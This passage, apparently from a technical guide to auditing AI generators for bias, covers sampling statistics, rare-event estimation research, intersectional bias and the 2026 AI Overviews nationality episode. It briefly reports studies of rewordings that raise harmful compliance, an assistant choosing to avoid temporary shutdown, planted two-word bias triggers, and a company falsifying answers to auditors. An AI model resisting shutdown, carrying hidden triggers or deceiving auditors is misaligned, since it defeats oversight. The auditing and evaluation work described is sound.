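Under the ordinary sample size formula, auditors need about 122,500 outputs, each from a separately drawn prompt, to detect a departure of 0.4 points with 80% power. Even then, they would learn only that the average is slightly off, which a tiny labelling error could explain. If they knew which prompts were skewed, they would need only about 10 outputs from those prompts by the same formula, or 12 by an exact calculation.

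Most auditors will have a rough idea of where to look rather than an exact list. The table shows what happens if they examine a slice of the prompt population that contains all the skewed prompts and some balanced ones:

| Size of the slice | Share of men in its outputs | Outputs for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of prompts | 90% | 10 |
| 2% | 70% | 47 |
| 5% | 58% | 305 |
| 10% | 54% | 1,225 |
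| All prompts | 50.4% | 122,500 |

Doubling the slice roughly quadruples the number of outputs, so even a rough guess helps a great deal if it is right.

Auditors who can't guess which prompts are skewed can still check each prompt separately, if they sample enough prompts. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no skewed prompts, while a sample of 1,000 would include about ten. With 10 images per prompt, about seven of those ten would show at least nine men, but so would about 11 of the balanced prompts. Generating 30 new images for each of these 18 prompts would distinguish the skewed ones, which would average 27 men, from the balanced ones, which would average 15. The search would take about 10,500 images in total.

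### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, auditors divide the prompt population into groups called strata, sample each one separately, and weight the results by the strata's real sizes. If Wₕ is a stratum's share of all prompts, pₕ the share of men in its outputs and nₕ the number of outputs drawn from it, then:

overall share = Σ Wₕ pₕ

standard error = √( Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

Auditors can use the weights to take extra outputs from a small stratum without distorting the overall result. Suppose they suspect bias in prompts for leaders, which make up 1% of requests and in fact yield 90% men. A plain random sample of 10,000 outputs would include about 100 for leaders, giving a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points for that stratum. Taking 1,000 outputs for leaders and 9,000 for everything else would cut this margin to 1.9 points. The standard error of the overall share of men would rise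 only from 0.50 to 0.52 points.

The gain depends on choosing strata that separate skewed prompts from balanced ones. If the word "brilliant" caused the skew and were equally common in requests for leaders, nurses and farmers, every stratum would show 50.4% men, and the auditors would need 122,500 outputs from any one stratum to detect the skew in it.

Dividing a sample badly among the strata can also make the overall estimate less precise. If one stratum has 91% of the prompts and nine others have 1% each, and auditors take 1,000 outputs from each, the overall estimate from all 10,000 outputs is only as precise as one from a plain random sample of about 1,200. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 outputs that represent 91% of the prompts.

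### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual prompts or outputs. The auditors sample from a distribution q in which the bias is more common than in the real distribution p, and then weight each result to undo the change:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] × B(xᵢ)

B(xᵢ) is 1 if the result xᵢ shows the bias and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

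Σ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × B(x) = Σ p(x) B(x)

For example, suppose that 1% of requests are for a street festival, that 2% of the festival pictures contain a caricature, and that no other pictures do. The true rate of caricatures is then one in 5,000 pictures. A plain sample of 10,000 pictures would contain about two caricatures, so the standard error would be about 70% of the true rate. If festival prompts made up half the sample instead, the auditors would see about 100 caricatures. Each would have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate would be 100 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 5,000. The standard error would fall to about 10% of the true rate.

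Importance sampling can give a wrong answer that looks precise if q undersamples some of the prompts that produce bias. Suppose that the other prompts also produce one caricature per 10,000 pictures, which raises the true rate to about 3 in 10,000. The auditors' 5,000 pictures from those prompts will contain no caricature 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be about a third too low. If one caricature appears, its weight of 1.98 doubles the estimate. The average over many audits is still correct, but any one audit is likely to be too low. If the auditors left out the other prompts, the average would be wrong as well.

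### Making rare outputs more common

Auditors can reweight prompts on any generator, because they only need to know how often users type each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reweighted the answers to a single prompt, which requires access to the model's internals. They made each language model misbehave more often by shifting its internal states by the average difference between those for bad and good text. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

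A strongly altered model gives more bad answers, but they may be answers the original would almost never give. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or switched back to the original after the opening words, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

Some of the tests used harmless questions that could prompt a model to flatter the user or make up facts, with 20 questions for each behaviour. The others used 313 requests that a model should refuse. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour.

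The study also shows that checking one answer per prompt can miss harmful requests that a model sometimes complies with. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests it should refuse. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For one request to another model, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of compliance from about one in a million to 19%.

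In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without altering the model. They start many stories at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into bins. They copy stories in sparsely filled bins, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust the stories' weights so that each bin keeps its total probability. The final estimate is the total weight of the stories that show the behaviour.

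The researchers prove that this estimate is right on average whichever bins they choose, but the choice determines how much it varies. One story opening led to toxic text about once in 80,000 continuations. The researchers tried three kinds of bins based on the model's internal states, and compared them with random bins and plain sampling. By their estimate, two of the three kinds needed just under half as many samples as plain sampling, and the third needed about the same number. Random bins needed more than five times as many as plain sampling. They also gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, so an auditor using them would usually have concluded that the problem didn't exist.

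Keeping the original model helps when auditors later broaden their definition of a bad output, for example after complaints about a kind of caricature they hadn't considered. In another test, Liu and colleagues relaxed the definition of toxic text so that it covered 6.6 times as many stories, and reused the samples they already had. Two methods that had steered towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. Estimates from bins based on internal states were within about 2%.

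### Projecting to more prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of prompts to predict the worst result among a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate pᵢ, the probability that prompt i produces the behaviour, from repeated outputs or from the probabilities the model gives to particular words.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ), which rises as the probability rises.
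3. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
4. Find the score that only one in n prompts should exceed by setting S to 1/n. This gives Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the wrong sign for b.)
5. Convert the score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

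Suppose a story generator occasionally insults a character's nationality, and the probability p of an insult is at least 0.1% for the worst 1% of prompts and at least 1% for the worst 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The fitted line predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 3.07 and then 2.05. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce an insult about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

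In their main test, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for information that a model should withhold. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

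The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given the average error, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of more than 100. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates matter most to an auditor because they can lead the auditor to pass a generator that should fail.

The method was more accurate for behaviour that was less rare. In one test, an assistant chose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a temporary shutdown, under many instructions about its role. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of the worse choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no tested instruction has made that choice more likely than not, but in those cases the average errors were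 14 and 18 points, respectively.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each prompt is used once:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The chance that at least one prompt produces an insult can be high even if no prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 20,000 chance of producing an insult, the chance of at least one insult is over 99%. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for a simpler method.

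Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Forecasts based on 30% of 7,725 reworded requests closely matched the other 70%. However, the researchers split the prompts at random, and each request had 25 wordings, so almost every request must have appeared in both parts. This is good evidence that the forecasts extend to new wordings, but not that they extend to new requests.

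### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier set out the general problem. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of its output, the task is to estimate:

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

If the probability that an input produces biased output is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

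One study tested methods for estimating how often small models produce rare tokens. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The study used tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. It established the true rates with 4.3 billion inputs and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model.

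Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it has to find inputs that trigger the token, and its estimate is zero if it finds none. Wu and Hilton's main alternative splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so n states give n² combinations. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

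Adaptive multilevel splitting instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It uses a score s that measures how close an example is to the event, and raises a threshold in steps L₁, L₂ and so on up to the final level τ:

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ τ | s ≥ the level before)

An algorithm can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by splitting it into six steps, each with a 10% chance. At each step, it discards the examples that score below a threshold, copies the others, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them above the threshold. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this method to the internal states of Wu and Hilton's models. They scored each state by the target token's lead over its closest rival token.

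They also changed how to grade the estimates. For a true probability t and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's penalty was:

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite:

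∫ₜᵉ (u − t)(u + ε)^(−α) du

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two errors count about equally, and higher values penalize underestimates more.

The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. At α = 2, the recombination method ranked first because it tends to overestimate. An auditor deciding whether to pass a generator has good reason to prefer a method that overestimates, while a developer with limited time to investigate might prefer one that raises fewer false alarms.

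These results are for single-token events in models with at most four layers. Multilevel splitting also relies on an approximate distribution of the model's internal states, and some states it explores may not correspond to any real input.

### Which assumptions carry over to bias

These methods apply most directly to outputs that are bad on their own, such as caricatures. A caricature either appears or doesn't, so auditors can substitute it for the behaviours in these studies if they can label it reliably. Multilevel splitting also needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to being a caricature. Auditors can already use stratified sampling and prompt reweighting on image generators, but the methods that reweight or redirect unfinished text would need adapting to images.

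The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption may be more realistic for bias than for deliberate misuse, because most people who ask for a picture of a judge aren't changing their wording to defeat a safeguard. But a forecast for one app may not apply to another. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) found that measures of bias and toxicity varied more across sets of prompts for a single language model than across different models on the same set.

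Skewed prompts are harder to audit because one picture of a male judge isn't an instance of bias. An auditor could treat "the picture shows a man" as the behaviour, so that pᵢ is the true share of the prompt's pictures that show a man, and forecast how many prompts would exceed 90%. Jones and colleagues didn't test their method on demographic skew, so this use of it is an inference. The auditor would also need a second forecast for women, because the ten prompts with the most men can't be used to estimate how many prompts produce mostly women.

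The closest test, *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025), extrapolated bias towards individual people in classifiers, not generators. The researchers switched a person's race or another protected attribute, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and fitted an extreme value distribution to the largest changes. The fit was valid in 95% of cases. For a neural network that predicts high incomes, they forecast that the largest disadvantage in 1,000 interactions would be 0.42 for Black people and 0.14 for white people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard correction improved a measure of average fairness but raised the largest disadvantage forecast for Black people in 2,000 interactions from 0.47 to 0.81.

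Those classifiers give the same score each time, whereas auditors have to estimate an image generator's true shares from samples. Chance inflates the largest gaps, as described earlier, so a line fitted to the ten largest would project this noise into even larger gaps among a million prompts. Auditors could reduce the problem by generating several hundred new images for the prompts with the largest apparent gaps before fitting the line. With some text generators, they could avoid it by reading the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly.

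Generating more images from the same prompts can't help if none of those prompts is skewed. In the earlier example, where 1% of prompts yield 90% men, 100 randomly drawn prompts have a 37% chance of all being balanced. In that case, every tested prompt would have a true share of 50% men, and no curve fitted to those shares could predict the prompts at 90%.

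## Bias that appears only in combinations

Auditors who check one feature at a time can miss a large bias, because opposite skews cancel when they average over the other features. Suppose that an image generator produces these shares of men for two occupations in two settings:

| | In a city | In a village | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Teacher | 10% | 90% | 50% |
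| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each occupation and each setting, taken alone, matches a reference of equal shares of men and women. But users who ask for a doctor in a city get a man nine times out of ten, while those who ask for a doctor in a village get a woman nine times out of ten.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example for a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "reject". The population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and the classifier accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else. It therefore accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues also found violations of this kind on real data when they trained classifiers with standard methods.

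Exact cancellation depends on how often each combination occurs. If 70% of the requests for each occupation were set in a city, 66% of the doctors and 34% of the teachers would be men, and a check by occupation would reveal the skew. Partial cancellation is more likely in practice, and it makes a skew look smaller than it is.

Auditors can measure the effect of a combination by calculating how much the gap between two occupations changes with the setting. In the table, the share of men among doctors minus the share among teachers is +80 points in a city and −80 points in a village, a difference of 160 points. The difference would be zero if the setting affected both occupations equally. Estimates of this difference are less precise than estimates of the average gap. With 400 images split evenly among the four cells and shares near 50%, the standard error is 10 points for the difference and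 5 points for the average. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power takes about 3,140 images for the difference and 785 for the average.

Cancellation can also hide a bias from auditors who check every pair of features. Suppose prompts vary in occupation, setting and time of day, with two options for each. If the table above applied during the day and its opposite applied at night, the output would average 50% men for every combination of two features.

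### The Gemini episode

In August 2026, internet users noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, gave different advice to someone "alone with" another person depending on that person's nationality. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, credit a Reddit user with the discovery. When they tested it for the news site Futurism, "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. They got similar advice for an Indian. Euronews reported that the suggestion for a Briton was to make a cup of tea.

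The reports give different starting dates. Euronews writes that users had been testing the pattern since 23 August, when the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video about it. But Futurism published its article on 20 August, and Euronews itself dates Google's reply on X to the same day. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, also describes seeing an Instagram post about the problem on Thursday, 20 August. The story therefore began to spread widely in France on the 23rd, at least three days after the first reports in English.

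Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, quotes the answers in the French video. For an Italian, the summary recommended enjoying the Italian charm but listening to one's intuition if one felt unsafe. For an Algerian, the second sentence gave the police number to call in case of danger. Both answers mentioned safety, so a labeller that recorded only whether safety came up would have found no difference.

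Mitra, who studies search engines, repeated the test and got the warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". Saliou tried the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots for the French site Next. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, repeated the experiment with several models and origins for the site Numerama. These tests suggest that the problem extends beyond Google's search page. They are not exact replications, though, because a chatbot is a different system from AI Overviews and, according to Euronews, the statement had to be rephrased as a question for ChatGPT and Claude.

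Google agreed that the results were "not what they should be" and promised improvements. It also said the responses varied with the exact search and were not specific to any one group. The pattern had exceptions; for a Haitian, for example, the answer was that nationality made no difference.

The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports second-hand that Google told Futurism the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. It also reports that queries about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, while one about a person from Virginia Beach still produced a warning. The item appeared on the same day as the French video, so Google may have fixed English queries first, or the comedian may have recorded her searches earlier. Euronews reports that by 26 August HuffPost was getting only generic answers or requests for more context.

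The consistent direction across several testers is good evidence that nationality affected the answers, but weaker evidence that the combination with "alone" was responsible. To test that, auditors would need a two-by-two comparison, such as "I'm alone with" and "I'm having lunch with", each followed by "an Italian" and "an Algerian". If the warnings for Algerians also appeared in the lunch prompts, the bias would be about nationality in general. Unlike the English, the French wording also indicates gender, since "seule" means that the user is a woman and "un Algérien" that the other person is a man.

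Auditors would also have to repeat each query. Mitra suggests that results probably varied by place, time and user, and perhaps by chance. If every query had a 50% chance of producing a warning, regardless of nationality, a single comparison would still show a warning for the Algerian and none for the Italian a quarter of the time. Ten runs of each would be enough to confirm a large difference, such as nine warnings against one (p ≈ 0.001).

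### Counting the combinations

Testing every combination soon requires too many images. If the auditors in the worked audit add 20 settings and 10 nationalities to their 100 occupations, they have 100 × 20 × 10 = 20,000 combinations to test. Detecting a 10-point departure from 50% with 80% power takes 194 images per combination, or 3.88 million in total. At the 5.04 seconds per image that Rahman and colleagues reported, one machine would take about 226 days to generate and score them. A Bonferroni correction for 20,000 tests would raise the total to about 15 million images.

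Auditors need far fewer images if they test only pairs of features. There are 2,000 pairs of an occupation and a setting, 1,000 of an occupation and a nationality, and 200 of a setting and a nationality. Generating 194 images for each occupation and setting, spread evenly over the nationalities, takes 388,000 images. The same images provide 388 for each occupation and nationality, and 1,940 for each setting and nationality. This is a tenth of the number needed to test every combination of all three features, but the audit misses skews that cancel out within a pair.

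### Covering every pair

A covering design is a list of prompts in which every pair of values appears at least once. For the audit above, the auditors can build one as follows:

1. Number the occupations from 0 to 99, the settings from 0 to 19 and the nationalities from 0 to 9.
2. Write one prompt for each combination of occupation and setting.
3. Add the two numbers and use the last digit of the sum to choose the nationality. Occupation 37 in setting 15 gives 52, so the prompt gets nationality 2.

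The result is 2,000 prompts. Each occupation appears twice with each nationality, and each setting appears ten times with each nationality. No design could use fewer, because there are 2,000 pairs of occupation and setting and each prompt contains only one. A fourth feature with ten values, such as age bands, would raise the number of full combinations to 200,000, but a covering design could still use only 2,000 prompts.

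Software testers find pairs of settings that crash a program by using designs that include every pair at least once. One run per pair is enough if the crash happens every time, but a generator's bias is usually a matter of probability, so a design that covers every pair can still miss it. If a pair of words produces a caricature 30% of the time, the chance of missing it is 70% with one picture and only 3% with ten. One picture per pair is almost useless for detecting a skew in gender, because a balanced generator could also have produced that picture.

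Even two pictures per prompt can reveal that the share of men varies between prompts when every average is 50%. If every prompt is balanced, the two people will have the same gender 50% of the time. If the shares of men are 90% and 10%, as in the table of doctors and teachers, they will match 82% of the time. If the shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected match rate is 54.5%. With 2,000 prompts, and so 4,000 images, the standard error of the match rate is only 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect that difference. A high match rate doesn't identify the skewed prompts, and it can also come from a labeller that makes more errors in some settings than in others.

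The auditors could look for the skewed prompts with the two-round search described earlier, generating ten images per prompt and then 30 new ones for each prompt that looks skewed. If 20 of the 2,000 prompts show one gender in 90% of their images and the rest are balanced, the search takes about 21,700 images and finds about 15 of the 20. It would miss most milder skews, because a prompt that shows one gender 60% of the time has a 5% chance of reaching the second round.

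When a prompt produces skewed output, any of its three features could be responsible. The auditors can change one feature at a time and see when the skew disappears. They can't rely on suspicious wording as a guide, because researchers have shown that someone can plant a bias in a generator that appears only when a prompt contains two particular ordinary words. Testing enough prompts to cover every pair of values also leaves out 90% of the 20,000 combinations of all three features.

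### Why searching all subgroups is hard

Auditors who already have a large set of labelled outputs might hope to search it for every subgroup with an unusual result. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning. They consider a collection of possible groups, such as all those that combine protected attributes like race, gender and disability. For each group, they calculate:

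weighted gap = group's share of the population × |acceptance rate in the group − overall acceptance rate|

The auditor has to find a group whose weighted gap exceeds a tolerance, or establish that there is none. The argument that this amounts to learning runs roughly as follows:

1. If a group has a large weighted gap, knowing whether someone belongs to it helps predict whether the classifier accepts them.
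2. Finding such a group therefore means finding a rule, from a fixed collection, that predicts the classifier's decisions better than a trivial guess.
3. Researchers call this weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule in the collection has to fit perfectly, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than a trivial guess.
4. The reverse also holds. Given any learning problem, one can treat its yes-or-no labels as the decisions of a classifier and ask an auditor to find a group with an unusual rate. The group that the auditor finds is a useful rule for predicting the labels.
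5. A fast method that always succeeded at auditing would therefore always succeed at learning too. But learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "black and female and disabled".

The hard part of finding bias in combinations of attributes is searching through the groups, not collecting enough data. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ groups, so 20 attributes give about a million. Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to estimate a rate for all of them at once, to within ε, grows only in proportion to d/ε². Doubling the number of attributes therefore doubles the data needed but squares the number of groups to search.

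Searching for biased groups can work on ordinary data even though it is computationally hard in the worst case. The search is equivalent to a learning problem, so auditors can use standard learning methods. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to search a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups. But if such a search finds nothing, it may have missed a biased group.

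In the example of the doctors and teachers, an auditor could train a regression to predict the gender of the person in each picture from the occupation and the setting. With only one term for each feature, the auditor would find no effect, because neither feature makes a difference on average. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to add a term for the combination. With 100 occupations, 20 settings and 10 nationalities, the pairs alone add more than 3,000 possible terms.

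Before searching, auditors also have to limit which groups they will consider. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define groups afterwards, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassified. Similarly, a group defined as "the prompts that produced ten men" will always look biased towards men. Auditors can guard against this by searching for groups in one half of the outputs and testing them on the other half.

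### Very small groups

Combining attributes soon produces groups that are too small to measure. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. An audit of 10,000 people would average about four per group, and many groups would have none. Some of these small groups matter a great deal because they face discrimination, such as Hungarian Roma in housing and French people of North African descent in the labour market.

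Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap deals with the statistical problem by relaxing the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this gives the least protection to people who may need it most. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the population can be up to 10 percentage points from the average, and one that makes up 2% can be up to 50 points away. For a group below 1%, no gap is large enough to make the classifier fail the test.

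They also argue that the weighting can discourage data collection. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for some group. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If auditors collect more data and the group's share grows to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the classifier hasn't changed. (The paper prints 0.014.) This objection applies only if auditors measure a group's size by its share of their data. Kearns and colleagues define it as a share of the underlying population, which extra sampling doesn't change. The first objection still applies. Weighting by size is reasonable for estimating how many people a bias affects, but not for deciding whether a particular group gets acceptable results.

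As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance, c, for every group instead of equal performance. If m is a group's measured performance and n its number of observations, they describe two tests:

Optimist: declare a violation if m + 1.64 √( m(1 − m)/n ) < c for some group

Pessimist: declare the model fair only if m − 1.64 √( m(1 − m)/n ) > c for every group

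For a generator, m could be the share of requests naming a group that produce a matching picture. Suppose the minimum is 70%, the true share is 80% for all 2,592 groups, and auditors generate ten pictures for each group. The optimist's test fails a group if four or fewer of its pictures match. It would wrongly fail about 17 groups by chance, so the auditors need simultaneous bounds, which Himmelreich and colleagues leave out of these formulas for simplicity. If a group's true share were only 50%, the test would still miss it about 62% of the time.

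The pessimist's test requires at least nine good pictures out of ten for every group. Each group has only a 38% chance of meeting that requirement, so the generator would almost certainly fail. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 520 pictures per group, or 1.35 million in total. Neither test removes the uncertainty about small groups, but each makes clear who is disadvantaged by it.

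Auditors can request as many pictures of a Hungarian Roma architect as they can afford, even if real data on such people are scarce. They can do this only for groups that a prompt can name. When they want to know whom the generator shows by default, groups it rarely shows remain small in the sample. Mucher and colleagues found 172 Black people in about 15,000 Imagen pictures, so dividing them by two genders and three age bands would leave an average of 29 in each group.

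Auditors might also estimate a small group's result from those of larger groups that contain it. For example, they could estimate the result for Hungarian Roma architects by combining the figures for Roma people, Hungarians and architects. This reduces random error but assumes that the combination has little effect of its own. For the doctors and teachers, this method would estimate 50% for all four cells.

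### Choosing prompts adaptively

An auditor who can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers may need far fewer of them. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study how many are necessary. Their auditor has a pool of examples of people from several groups that don't overlap, and submits selected examples to a classifier to estimate the largest difference in average output between any two groups.

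Ajarra and Basu's method, ALeBi, learns only how a classifier's outputs compare across groups. It mostly queries the classifier on examples whose answers would narrow down the remaining possibilities, and it can show where the disparities are largest. Established alternatives are to reconstruct the whole classifier and use the copy to calculate the difference between groups, or to sample each group and compare the averages.

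Apart from a constant factor, they prove that any auditor needs at least this many queries:

max{ (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ) × min(s, 1/(2ε)), (1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)) × DS }

Here ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of missing it. DS, the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, measures how complex the possible patterns of disparity are. The inter-group star number, s, measures how many isolated disparities could exist without affecting the answers elsewhere. If a disparity could occur independently in each of s places, the auditor has to check each one separately. The limit of 1/(2ε) applies because disparities too small to change the result by more than ε don't matter.

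ALeBi has an upper bound that is the smallest of three expressions. The first is:

n = (DS + ln(4/δ)) / ε

The second upper bound is roughly proportional to s × ln(n/s), which is much smaller than n if s is small. In an invented example with an error of 0.01, a 5% chance of missing it, a DS of 10 and an s of 20, the lower bound is about 19 queries, the first upper bound about 1,440 and the second about 190, ignoring constant factors. Choosing questions adaptively can therefore help a lot when disparities follow a simple pattern, but much less when they could be anywhere.

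Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that falsifies answers when it notices that the audit is finding bias. A robust version of ALeBi keeps nearly the same guarantee if the chance of a false answer stays below one half. This matters for commercial generators because a company could in principle recognise an auditor's prompts.

These results are for classifiers, and the numbers don't carry over directly to generators, because one query is enough to test a case on a classifier but not on a generator. At 194 images per prompt, the 190 queries in the example would become about 37,000 images. Nobody knows DS and s for an image generator either, so auditors can't use the formulas to decide when to stop.

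The adaptive strategy itself still applies. If the first results show that village doctors are mostly women, the auditors can next try village lawyers, or doctors in a small town, instead of continuing through a fixed list. This works when related prompts have related biases. If a single combination of occupation, setting and nationality is skewed and all related combinations are balanced, auditors can't use earlier results to find it, and testing 2,000 of the 20,000 combinations gives them a 10% chance of including it.

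## Searching for biases nobody listed

Suppose none of the 100 judges in the worked audit uses a wheelchair. The auditors labelled the images only for perceived gender, so they won't notice, even if they generate a million more. A longer list of attributes helps them find biases only in the attributes listed. *BiasIG* covers sex, race and age, so an audit with that list would miss this too. Even the 1,580 associations in StereoTales link only the 19 attributes its researchers had chosen.

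To find biases that nobody has listed, auditors need other sources of ideas. Researchers have taken ideas from language models, the generator's internal workings and the generator's users.

### Asking a language model what to check

*TIBET* (2023) describes an early method that uses GPT-3, a language model, to list ways the pictures from a prompt might be biased and to generate alternative prompts for each. The researchers then compare the pictures from the original prompt with those from the alternatives, as in a test with paired prompts, except that software chooses the pairs.

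Later researchers often compare their methods with *OpenBias* (2024), by D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues. It has three stages:

1. A language model reads a set of captions and proposes possible biases. For each one, it writes a question and a fixed set of answers, such as "What is the person's gender?" with "male" and "female".
2. The generator makes pictures from the captions.
3. A model that answers questions about images labels every picture, and the auditors calculate how unevenly the answers are spread.

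The score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. With k possible answers, and pᵢ as the share of pictures that get answer i, it is:

severity = 1 + ( Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ) / log k

The score is 0 if all the answers are equally common and 1 if every picture gets the same answer. With two answers, a split of 70% to 30% scores 0.12 and a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.53. Equal shares are therefore always the reference, whether or not they make sense for the attribute. The score also depends on which answers the language model lists. Five pictures of men and five of women score 0 if the answers are "male" and "female", but 0.37 if the language model adds "unclear".

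D'Incà and colleagues used 100 captions for each bias and 10 images for each caption. People who judged the images agreed with the software about the direction of a bias only 67% of the time, so auditors should check the software's findings by eye.

The method finds a bias only if the language model proposes it and the labelling model can detect it. In a test in *AutoDebias* (2025), *OpenBias* was 31.1% accurate, compared with 91.6% for a newer method that was given ten examples. *OpenBias* wasn't designed for details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo. The test used only images in which human checkers clearly saw the bias, so both methods would probably do worse in a real audit.

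Auditors can also count whatever appears in the pictures, without proposing biases first. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) prompted 103 models for pictures of 100 random objects. Software captioned each picture, and the researchers counted every object in the captions that the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as a tree behind an apple. The count misses anything the captions leave out. The researchers also excluded common colour words, which had distorted some results, so the method wouldn't detect a model that made every car white. With three pictures per object, the counts describe a model's general tendencies but provide little evidence about how it depicts any one object.

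### Searching for narrow prompts

In *OpenBias*, the auditors supply the captions. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, search for the prompts as well. They want prompts that leave a lot open but produce much the same picture every time. To score a prompt, they do the following:

1. A language model writes 15 more specific versions of the prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", these include "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a doctor in a busy emergency room".
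2. The generator makes 15 images from the original prompt.
3. CLIP rates how well each version i matches each image j, which gives a table of 225 similarities, Sᵢⱼ.
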